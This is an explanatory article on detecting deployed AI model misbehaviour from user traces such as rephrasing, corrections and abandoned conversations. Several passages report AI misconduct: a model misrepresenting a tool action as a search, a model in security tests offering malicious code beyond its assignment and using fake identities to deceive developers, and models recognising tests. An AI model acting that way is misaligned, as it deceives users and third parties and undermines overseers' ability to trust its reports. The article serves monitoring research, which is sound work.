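# Using ordinary usage traces to detect AI model misbehaviour after deployment

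## What usage traces are and what they are meant to detect

A usage trace is a recorded user action, in or around a conversation with an AI model, that may reflect how well the model served the user. Examples include rephrasing a question, correcting an answer, pressing a thumbs-down button, asking for a human and closing the window. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already use some of these traces. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that model's release, describes a router that picks which of several models should answer a question. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as users switching from one model to another. It is harder to use traces for monitoring, where a developer needs to detect that a released model is making errors, deceiving people or causing harm, while there is still time to act.

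### One refund question with four endings

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on a language model. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. A customer whose kettle arrived 20 days ago asks whether she can still send it back, and the assistant tells her the refund window closed after 14 days.

She might rephrase her question, saying that the kettle came on the 3rd and she has the receipt, and ask whether she can return it. She might close the window and do nothing more. She might press thumbs-down and write that the shop's own website gives 30 days. Or she might type "thanks" and give the kettle to her sister.

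Every case leaves a trace in the log, though in the last case the trace is misleading. The thumbs-down and the complaint are explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose. The repeated question and the early exit are at most implicit feedback, because someone has to infer a judgement from what the user did next. That inference can be wrong, since customers also ask again because they forgot a detail, or leave because they were interrupted. "Thanks" is harder to classify, because the customer may mean that the answer was right or may just be polite. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, gives cautious instructions for scoring a reaction, under which thanks for the effort, silence and moving on without a word count as no clear verdict.

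Researchers differ on what counts as explicit or implicit feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) class feedback that users type in the chat unprompted as implicit, even "Great job!", and contrast it with judgements that a service asks for. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a bare yes or no, received a full sentence and replied, "I said YES or NO only." That reply is implicit feedback by Liu and colleagues' definition, but explicit if feedback is classified by the user's purpose. Comparing how often two studies find each kind therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

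A turn is one message, by the user or by the model. Liu and colleagues write a conversation as a sequence u₁, m₁, u₂, m₂ and so on, where u is a user turn and m is a model turn. They label every user turn after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback. In the refund case, the model gives the wrong rule in m₁ and the customer reacts in u₂. If the customer leaves instead, there is no u₂, so a program that reads only messages has no reaction to analyse. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when the user gives no overt sign of it. By this definition, the refund failure is visible if the customer complains, but invisible if the customer leaves or says thanks. They classify 79% of the failures in a large set of public ChatGPT logs as invisible.

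### Error, deception and harm

Misbehaviour covers three things that a developer might hope to detect. An error is a reply that is false or that fails to do what the user asked. Deception is a reply that misrepresents what the model did or believes. Harm is damage to a person, who may be the user or someone who never saw the conversation. Small changes to the refund case produce any one of them without the other two.

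An error can occur on its own. Suppose the assistant reads an outdated policy page and faithfully repeats its 14-day return period to a customer whose kettle arrived yesterday. The period is wrong, but she returns the kettle that week and gets her refund, so nobody loses anything.

In a case of deception alone, the assistant says that the refund limit is 30 days and that it has just checked the policy page, but the page failed to load and it guessed. The guess is right and the refund goes through. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar behaviour in ChatGPT, "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. A user who gets the right answer has little reason to object.

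An assistant can cause harm even when its answer is accurate and the user is happy with it. Suppose a customer gives a neighbour's order number and asks how to send the refund to a different card. The assistant explains the procedure correctly and the customer is delighted, but the neighbour loses the refund. Agents, which use software tools as well as answer questions, can affect many more people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on a model that OpenAI released that September. In simulated security exercises, the model offered malicious code to an open-source project outside its assignment and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. Real developers would have left no trace in the conversation, because they would not have been its users.

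People argue most about deception. In the Communications of the ACM article *Would AI Lie to You?*, the computer scientist James Hendler states the basic objection that an AI system cannot lie, because lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it and an AI system has no intentions. One response is to leave intention out of the definition. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever process produced it. In its example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might say this because it lacks the facts, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because the false belief serves an objective it has, such as keeping the user engaged. This definition makes the 14-day answer deceptive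 once the assistant gives it regularly, even if the cause is an outdated policy page, and so barely distinguishes error from deception. The paper restores the distinction within its definition by separating misleading output that is a side effect of training from output that a model selects to advance an objective.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a response as deceptive when it systematically misleads in service of some objective other than giving the user truthful information. The paper applies this definition with a grader, a language model prompted to judge whether a reply shows a given behaviour. The grader's instructions exclude ordinary errors, open harm without deception, and deceptive plans that the model being graded considers and then rejects.

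OpenAI's working definition is the most practical of these for monitoring. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive when it "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". A developer can check part of that without settling whether models have intentions. For example, the assistant may say it read the policy page when the tool log shows that the page never loaded. Belief is harder to check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty, stating something the system "believes" to be false, from incompetence, stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. It acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. Users are nearly always in that position. The customer cannot open the reasoning and logs that determine whether the sentence about 14 days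 is a mistake or a deception.

### How good a signal is

Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations with the refund assistant contain a failure. A program flags every conversation in which the customer rephrases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Success | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common a failure is among all conversations, before anyone consults a signal: 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the signal flags, 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of successful conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged, 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that really contain a failure, and it comes to only 30 of 125, or 24%. Three flags in four are false alarms, from a signal that sounded rather good. With b for the base rate, s for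 sensitivity and c for specificity, the relation is

positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)·(1 − b)).

Machine-learning researchers call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". The American think tank AEI, summarising OpenAI's results for GPT-5, gives 81% precision and 84% recall for a monitor that looks for deceptive reasoning. That monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, so we can infer little from its scores about what user behaviour can reveal. When Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find user feedback in whole conversations, it reached 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. Newer models should do better, but even a perfect score would only mean that the program had found every reaction, which does not establish that the model had failed in each case.

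The usefulness of a flag depends heavily on the base rate of the misbehaviour. Factual errors are common enough for flags to be useful. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% from the older o3 contain at least one major incorrect claim. Severe misbehaviour is far rarer. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step of 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, its monitor raised 34 flags (0.063%) for conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. If all 34 were real, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 60% and 90%, the positive predictive value drops from 24% to about 0.4%, so a reviewer would have to open about 270 flagged conversations to find one real case.

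A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the harm is done, or before other measures show the problem. Suppose the shop loads the wrong policy on a Monday, rephrasing rises from 4% to 7% of conversations by Tuesday, and refund disputes reach the accounts department two weeks after that Monday. Rephrasing then led the disputes by 13 days. If it had risen only on the day the disputes arrived, the shop would have learned nothing new from it.

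### Why developers want evidence from real use

Developers test models heavily before release, but the tests leave gaps. OpenAI says that the prompts in conventional evaluations may miss whole types of undesired behaviour, that the people who write them select for failures they already have in mind, and that models increasingly recognise tests, which can distort their behaviour. Its model GPT-5.2 classified conventional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time, and real traffic as tests only 5.4% of the time. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all of them test for fabricated content, 18% test for omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical environments.

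Logs record what people do with a model, in a volume that no test approaches. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages would occur 260 times a day, whereas OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Users can also know things that a model does not. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 42.7% of the errors unaided and 77.9% with simulated user feedback. Developers have begun to reuse real feedback. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on de-identified conversations (stripped of account links and identifying details) that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

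### The argument in five premises

The case for traces as a warning system needs five claims.

1. Users notice failures.
2. Users who notice act differently, and the service records the act.
3. The developer can tell the act apart from ordinary behaviour.
4. The act appears early enough to matter.
5. The developer can analyse it without breaching users' privacy or losing the signal.

The rates in the first three premises multiply. If users notice half of all failures, half of those who notice react in a way that is recorded, and a program recognises 80% of those reactions, sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. That can still be enough to detect repeated mistakes. If an assistant gave the wrong refund rule to 1,000 customers, there would be about 200 correct flags, and a shop could spot the pattern from far fewer. A failure that happens once, to one person, has only one chance of leaving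 a trace, so the rates must be much higher to catch rare disasters than repeated mistakes.

To notice the error, the customer has to know the 30-day rule or come across it later. Users also need a way to respond that leaves a record, and they need to know it exists. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study with 16 participants, the inexperienced users tended to abandon unsatisfactory conversations because they did not know they could give feedback. The third premise, specificity, can fail because a complaint can be genuine without pointing to a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to anyone asking the same question. Much of the rest expresses one user's wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards wants it vegan.

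Whether a warning comes in time depends on whom it is for. The customer who gives her kettle away and reads the website a month later may well complain, and although that is too late for her own refund, it is in time for the next customer's. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes privacy as a crucial obstacle to understanding how people use AI models, and built an automated tool, Clio, to analyse conversations in bulk while protecting privacy.

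The importance of each premise depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Errors are common, and users discover many of them when code fails to run or a website contradicts the answer. The second and third premises matter most for errors, namely that users react where the service can see it and that their reaction looks different from a conversation carrying on as normal.

Deception is hard for users to notice because the model misrepresents what they cannot inspect, and a successful deception leaves them satisfied. The way a deceptive answer is presented may make it even harder to notice. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers, and in 78% of comparisons the annotators said they would sooner follow the one the model had rated as easier to defend. If ordinary users respond in the same way, they will be least likely to question the deceptions that the model finds easiest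 to defend.

When a model's behaviour causes harm, the user may notice everything and still be content, because the harm falls on someone else, such as a neighbour or a stranger's software project. Detecting harm quickly matters more than detecting errors quickly, since a death can't be reversed the way a refused refund can. Privacy also matters more, because conversations that end in injury are likely to touch on health, sex or despair, which people most want to keep to themselves. These conversations are also rare enough that a method that reports only common patterns could miss them.

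## Rephrasing, repeating and correcting

A user who dislikes an answer can ask again or object in the next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted such messages into four kinds of negative feedback and added one positive kind for thanks and praise. One of the three then read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. They dropped the conversations that were offensive or not in English, and 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

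| Kind of feedback | What the user does | Example from the refund case | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again | "The kettle came on the 3rd. Can I return it?" | 37 |
| Point out an error with a correction | Objects and supplies what was wrong or missing | "No, your website gives 30 days." | 18 |
| Point out an error without a correction | Only objects | "That's wrong." | 13 |
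| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Are you sure? Is that 14 days from delivery?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

The shop can compare a correction with its policy page, whereas "That's wrong" only shows which answer to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as the mildest kind of negative feedback, a hint that the answer was on the right track but left something out. A rephrase is the hardest to recognise, because the user ignores the answer and starts again. "Can I return it?" can be identified as a complaint only when read with the message before it.

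Even people disagree about these labels. A second annotator reviewed the first 100 conversations, of which 68 were usable. The two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on whether a message was feedback, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both identified feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

The taxonomy builds on an older scheme that also had a category, "Ignore and Continue", for users who pass over an error without comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left this category out because applying it requires already knowing that the reply contained an error. A monitor that looks only for objections also misses the errors these users pass over.

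### Messages that resemble complaints

Suppose the assistant correctly says that the customer has 30 days. She might reply, "Can you put that in one sentence?" because she prefers a shorter answer. She might ask, "Could I swap it for a toaster instead?" because her goal has changed. Or she might ask a follow-up question, such as who pays the postage. All three messages stay on the subject and share words with earlier messages, but none of them indicates an error.

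*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), a study from Amazon's Alexa teams, illustrates the problem with two invented shopping dialogues. In one, a customer asks three times in slightly different words when a delivery will arrive, because the assistant twice has no answer. In the other, a customer asks the price of milk, is told it's $6 a gallon, and then asks about organic milk. Amazon's scoring model, which rates each turn from 0 (fine) to 1 (defective), gave the correct $6 answer a 0.90 because it had learned that when a similar question immediately follows an answer, the answer was usually defective.

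Studies also use the word "refinement" differently. The Amazon study uses it for the harmless milk question. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an attempt to fix a failed answer, and counts a "follow-up" as a sign that the user's goal was met. A rising "refinement rate" would therefore be neutral under the first definition but a bad sign under the second.

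Some cases stay ambiguous however carefully a reader defines the terms. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received one and typed "SHORTER". The user had marked the reply as dissatisfying, but the request had not mentioned length. Whether the model failed depends on whether it should have guessed that a bio needs to be brief.

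### How a program detects a rephrase

The first step in detecting a rephrase is to compare the wording of two successive user messages. The problem arose first in search engines, where people who get poor results often edit their query and try again. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) tested a simple rule on search logs. The rule counts the second query as a rephrase if it comes within five minutes of the first and the number of shared words, divided by the length of the longer query, is at least 0.35. This agreed with human judges on 77.1% of query pairs, and a trained classifier with more features agreed on 87.2%.

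The refund case shows how counting shared words can fail. "Can I still return my kettle" has six words, and "Can I return a kettle that came on the 3rd" has ten. They share four, so the pair scores 0.4 and is correctly flagged. "Can I still return my toaster" shares five of six words with the first message and scores 0.83, although it is a new question. *Beyond Clicks* reports the same problem with "weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city", which share four of their five words. It addresses this by splitting queries into phrases, so that "new york city" counts once and the overlap falls to half.

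The time between queries helps identify failed searches because people who got nothing useful try again quickly. In a week of search logs, queries followed within five minutes by an overlapping query had a click rate 39% below average. When the overlapping query came later, the click rate was 29% above average, perhaps because a satisfied searcher had gone on to a related topic. Five minutes suits search results, but a chatbot's answer can take longer to read and its code can take longer to run, so a developer would have to find a new limit.

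A classifier in *Beyond Clicks* used only the next query to judge whether a searcher was satisfied. It was correct in 79% of cases, compared with 39% for a rule that treated any click as success. This comparison makes rephrasing look more reliable than it is, because the people who labelled each searcher as satisfied or dissatisfied could see the next query when they decided. The test also excluded the roughly one-third of searches that had no next query.

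Programs can also check whether the reply in between addressed the request. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017), a study of customer-service bots, compared the meaning of the customer's first message with that of the reply. A similarity below 0.8 suggested that the bot had misunderstood. At or above 0.8, the bot had probably understood but given an unsatisfying answer, such as one that was too generic.

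*Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes ContReph, a model built for a large commercial voice assistant. Earlier detectors compared user requests two at a time. ContReph reads the whole session as one sequence, including the assistant's replies, with each turn tagged with the number of seconds between it and the original request. It predicts where in the session a successful rephrase starts and ends, or that there is none. In one session, a user says "Open the blinds", then "Open the blind", and finally "Open the right blind", which works. In another, the user asks how far away Twin Lakes, Iowa, is, gets no answer, and asks about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake instead. The requests in the second session are just as similar to each other, but they aren't rephrases because each one asks about a different place.

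On 5,463 sessions in which human annotators had found a rephrase, ContReph identified the exact rephrase 27.89 percentage points more often than the best pairwise detector. Removing the time tags lowered its score by only 1.37 points, so most of the gain came from reading the replies and the other turns. All of these sessions contained a rephrase that an older system had missed, so the result measures sensitivity and provides little information about false alarms. Amazon wanted ContReph to find the wording that eventually worked, so that the assistant could silently substitute it the next time someone said the wording that failed. This purpose differs from monitoring failures. For example, the Twin Lakes session counts as "no rephrase" even though the first request failed.

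A general-purpose language model can replace most of this machinery. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open-weight model, a description of their categories and a full conversation, and prompted it to copy out each piece of user text that contained feedback and name its category. A script then discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. Mixtral returned 134 passages for the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 were correct. Its positive predictive value for finding feedback, justified or not, was therefore 43%, and its sensitivity was 58%. Only 38 of the 58 correct passages also had the right category.

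Many of the false alarms were debatable. One user said, "I am interested to know how you work", received a general explanation, and asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral marked this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator marked it as a new question. The prompt may have encouraged such readings because it introduced the categories as responses "subsequent to errors in assistant utterances", which implies that the assistant had made an error. The method extracted 173,859 instances of feedback from the whole collection. If 43% of those are also correct, about 99,000 are incorrect.

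### Comparing the signal with users' own reports

Most of these studies judge a detector by whether it agrees with an outside reader. Saito and colleagues instead used a dataset in which users themselves marked the ChatGPT replies that had dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that came straight after a marked reply. These made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages in the English part of the dataset, which contains 107 conversations.

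The study scores each detector by AUPRC, roughly its average positive predictive value as it goes from flagging few messages to nearly all. Random guessing would score 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. The best result was 33.2%, from a small classifier trained on the user's latest two messages. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, scored 25.9% from the latest message alone. A small classifier given only the model's reply reached 32.0%, so for the strongest detectors, the user's reaction added almost nothing to what the reply already revealed. However, the dataset is small, and the scores varied by several points depending on how the researchers divided it.

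Detectors that looked for unusual changes between one message and the next did gain from having both. One detector's score rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it also received the previous message. The extra message helped most with short, abrupt messages such as "SHORTER". It did not help when users simply repeated a request. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, was dissatisfied with the result and typed "5 more". The detector missed the dissatisfaction because the two messages were nearly identical. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake when a user followed an explanation of a search function with a line of code, `displaySearchResults(results)`. It classified the jump in topic as dissatisfaction, but the user had reported none.

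Language also makes a difference, although the evidence is thin (20 Polish conversations and 26 Japanese ones). A Polish user asked the assistant to calculate how many seats each party had won, got an explanation of the voting method, and sent nearly the same request again, which the detector missed. A Japanese user asking about a television programme replied, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television", but had not marked the previous answer as dissatisfying. This reply is a clear correction under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' taxonomy. A developer looking for errors would want to see it whatever the user felt, so a low score for detecting dissatisfaction does not necessarily mean a low score for detecting errors.

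### How a fault at Bing looked like success

Companies can also see the trace and misread it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. The bug looked like a success by the measures Bing's executives had chosen as their top two long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search.

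People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, and the worse results made the advertisements more attractive. Bing counted consecutive identical queries within half an hour as one, so the extra queries had different wording, as rephrased queries do, and were not just the same words sent twice in a row.

Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session.

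A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More sessions per user is a good sign, because satisfied people come back, and Bing made this number a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, because people need more attempts to finish a task. But fewer can also be bad if people are giving up, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing this number only where users complete their tasks. A chatbot company that counted messages per user as engagement would repeat Bing's mistake, because the kettle customer who asks twice would look twice as engaged as one who got the right answer the first time.

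Long sessions are not always a bad sign either. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, had people judge 3,000 Bing sessions with at least three different queries on one subject. The judges considered 36% of the searchers to be struggling, 40% to be exploring a topic, and 23% to be exploring with some difficulty. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 distinct queries and struggling ones 4.36, a difference small enough to be chance, so the count could not separate the two groups. The groups did differ in how they worded their queries. People who were exploring moved steadily away from their first query, while people who were struggling kept returning to it. For a chatbot, one could similarly compare each of the user's messages with their first request as well as with their previous message.

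### What two public logs contain

Liu and colleagues adopted the four negative categories and asked when feedback occurs, what sort of request precedes it, and whether it can improve a model. They compared LMSYS with WildChat, a log of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They describe LMSYS users as mainly testing models, often with short, odd or ill-defined tasks. WildChat conversations are longer and closer to everyday needs. They labelled every user message after the first in 74 LMSYS and 34 WildChat conversations.

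| Messages with feedback | 2nd user message | 3rd | 4th | 5th and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 43 of 74 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 17 | 24 of 25 |
| WildChat | 30 of 34 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 | 85 of 86 |

Nearly all of the feedback was negative. These shares are far too high to serve as base rates for ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations were drawn from those in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and the WildChat sample is small. Long conversations also over-represent problems, since a user who is happy with an early answer has no need to keep writing. Liu and colleagues are more cautious in their summary than in their counts, and say only that feedback makes up more than half of user messages in later turns.

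To see whether users' requests were to blame, the team scored 1,000 requests of each type on seven criteria, including how specific and how complex they were. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.311, those that led to negative feedback 0.231, and those that led to praise 0.181. Vague requests therefore accounted for some of the complaints. In WildChat the averages were almost the same, at 0.314, 0.317 and 0.331. A developer comparing complaint rates between two groups of users would need to know whether both groups write equally clear requests, and the answer may differ between services.

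Praised LMSYS requests scored low because many were attempts at jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its safety rules), as Liu and colleagues found when they read them. Users praised the model when it complied, sometimes to coax it into going further. In both logs, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. A monitor that counted praise as success would record these conversations as going well. Refusals do not explain the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of replies in both logs and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere.

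Liu and colleagues then tried to use the complaints for training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn negative feedback, given either the request alone or the request and the user's complaint. The team trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each type, and compared them with copies trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests. Training on answers that used the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions. With WildChat data, for example, Vicuna scored 6.86 instead of 6.19. The same training lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users. Vicuna scored 23.4 instead of 28.7, and Mistral 31.8 instead of 56.2. All eight differences were statistically significant.

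Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely. A simpler method, rewarding praised replies and penalising criticised ones, also gave mixed results: it improved Mistral but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had reported better results from training on praised replies. A human judge preferred their trained models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But they started from models that had not been trained as chat assistants, which might have improved with almost any sensible conversations as training data.

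### What a rephrase shows about the model and about the request

The third premise requires a developer to distinguish a reaction to failure from ordinary behaviour. The most direct evidence on rephrasing comes from Sano, Kaji and Sassano's *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (2017). They took 1,000 pairs of similar but not identical requests from the logs of a Japanese voice assistant. The requests in each pair came from the same user within 30 minutes of each other. An expert developer of the assistant then worked out why the user had made each second request.

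| Cause of the second request | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No error | 38.7% |
| Assistant misheard the speech | 31.7% |
| Assistant misunderstood the request | 17.3% |
| Assistant understood but replied badly | 5.1% |
| First request made no sense | 5.9% |
| Action unsupported, or an outside service failed | 1.3% |

The service had failed in some way in 55% of the pairs. The share drops to about 35% without the cases of misheard speech, which don't occur in typed chat. Modern chatbots fail in different ways from a 2016 assistant, so the exact figure will not carry over, but it shows how far similar wording alone can mislead. The type of edit does little to help identify errors. Users added words in 27.1% of the pairs with no error and in 27.9% of those where the assistant had misunderstood. When the assistant said that it could not perform an action, users seldom rephrased at all, and Sano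 and colleagues infer that they gave up. An assistant that admits it can't do something therefore leaves less of a trace than one that gives a muddled answer.

Follow-up prompts carry some information about failure. Participants in *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collects people's reports on their own chatbot use, reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with a follow-up prompt and 12.0% of those without one. They reported no failure in the remaining 70% of conversations with a follow-up prompt.

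In Liu and colleagues' training experiment, much of what users asked for in their complaints was evidently not in their first message. Before training, they used a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, to compare the two sets of new answers from GPT-4o-mini. Given only the original request, the reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Given the complaint too, it preferred that answer in 48% and 44% of cases. Some of this difference may arise because an answer written in response to a complaint can read strangely without it. But the result fits a later study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which a larger share of models' improvements were substantive rather than stylistic when the models saw the user's feedback.

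A complaint with content can also help to locate the fault. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that runs the model over its own answer twice, once with the user's next message in view and once without. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), it computes

log P(word | request, next message) − log P(word | request).

A negative value means that the word became less likely once the model had read the user's reaction. If the customer objects that the website gives 30 days, the "14" in the answer should score low, and the probability of the words around it should hardly change. But the score depends on how the model interprets the objection, so a model that defers too easily to users would mark down a correct "30" just as readily if a mistaken customer insisted on 14.

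The third premise therefore holds better for some of these traces than for others. A bare rephrase shows that the reply did not match what the user now wants, but the cause may be the answer, a vague request or a new wish. A correction contains a claim that the shop can check, and if the policy page does say 30 days, the developer has found an error without guessing what the customer felt. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' hand count, corrections made up 18 of the 92 negative messages.

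## Abandoning a conversation

Rephrasing and correcting both require a next message, and many users never send one. Abandonment means a user stops after a reply without reacting to it and does not resume within a set time. The time limit is a convention. Bing's experimenters used 30 minutes, while a team at Google waited 24 hours before counting a search as abandoned.

Suppose the kettle customer asks whether she can still return it, and the assistant correctly replies that the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. She types nothing more. She may have got what she needed, been interrupted, or decided to phone the shop instead. She may also have given up because the reply did not explain how to start a return and she did not want to ask again. In every case, the log contains the same question and reply.

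Even when users take a question elsewhere, the answer they got may not have been bad. People switch search engines because the results disappoint them, but *Why Searchers Switch*, by Guo, White and colleagues, also lists wanting to verify a result, wanting wider coverage, personal preference and accident. The customer who phones the shop may only want a person to confirm the rule. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked people why they were abandoning a web search as they did so, also surveyed them afterwards, and found that one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction.

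### Good abandonment in web search

Search companies faced this problem first. They had long treated a click as a sign that a result was useful. At first they also treated abandonment, or leaving without clicking, as a sign of dissatisfaction, according to *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016). That assumption became unreliable once search engines showed forecasts, share prices and phone numbers on the results page. Someone who searched for the weather in New York and saw the forecast had no reason to click. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page meets the user's need without a click or a further query.

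The three, who worked at Google, sampled abandoned searches from its 2008 logs, made on phones and PCs in the United States, Japan and China. They could not ask the searchers what they had wanted, so they judged each search in two steps. First they judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A weather query could pass, but "free ringtones" could not, because the person presumably wanted a download. In the United States, 54.8% of abandoned phone searches and 31.8% of abandoned PC searches passed. The lowest share was 19.0%, for PCs in Japan. These shares are upper bounds and include doubtful cases. The three then checked the page Google had returned. It clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the phone searches that had passed the first step, and in 56% of the PC searches.

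One of the three described a search of his own that their method would have misclassified. He was watching a basketball game in which IUPUI was playing, searched for the name on his phone, read on the results page which university it was, and put the phone away. Their rules treated that query as a request for a website, so the search would have counted as a bad abandonment.

Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, had sixty people carry out short tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score, and rate how satisfied they were. The team counted any search without a click as abandoned. They tested a simple rule that predicts a person is satisfied if they neither click nor reword the query, and 45% of its predictions of satisfaction were correct. The best classifier, which also used swipes and what was on the screen, labelled 75% of the abandoned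 searches correctly. This was a modest gain, since predicting dissatisfaction every time would have been right for 68% of them.

Abandonment is still ambiguous now that search engines write answers with language models. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal et al., 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed search sessions with the help of video recordings and considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful. Microsoft had deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so this is not the rate in ordinary traffic. Within the sample, counting every abandoned query as a failure would have been wrong about half the time, as would counting every one as a success.

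A chatbot gives its whole answer on the page, often with nothing to click. Its developer therefore starts in the position that search companies took years to reach.

### What can separate the four cases

Four further observations help, if the service records them.

| Observation | What the service must log | What it still confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last reply | When the reply finished and when the user next did anything | Slow reading, trying the answer out, an interruption, giving up |
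| Copied text | Each copy action, the text and the time | Using the answer, checking it elsewhere, pasting it into a complaint |
| The same request later | The wording of requests and an identifier that links one person's conversations | A failed answer, a forgotten answer, a similar question about another order |
| Leaving the product | Account activity over weeks or months | Dissatisfaction, a cheaper rival, no further need |

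Time is the easiest to record and says little by itself. Williams and colleagues found no detectable correlation between satisfaction and total time on the results page. They did slightly better by estimating how long the answer itself had been in front of the user:

reading time = sum over all screen views of (seconds the view lasted × share of the screen the answer filled).

If the refund rule fills half of the customer's screen for ten seconds, that counts as five seconds of reading time. Reading time divided by the size of the answer had a correlation of 0.10 with users' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Whether the user then reworded the query had a much stronger correlation (−0.35), though this was partly because of how the team labelled queries. Within each satisfying task, they labelled only the last query as satisfying, so any query followed by another counted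 as dissatisfying.

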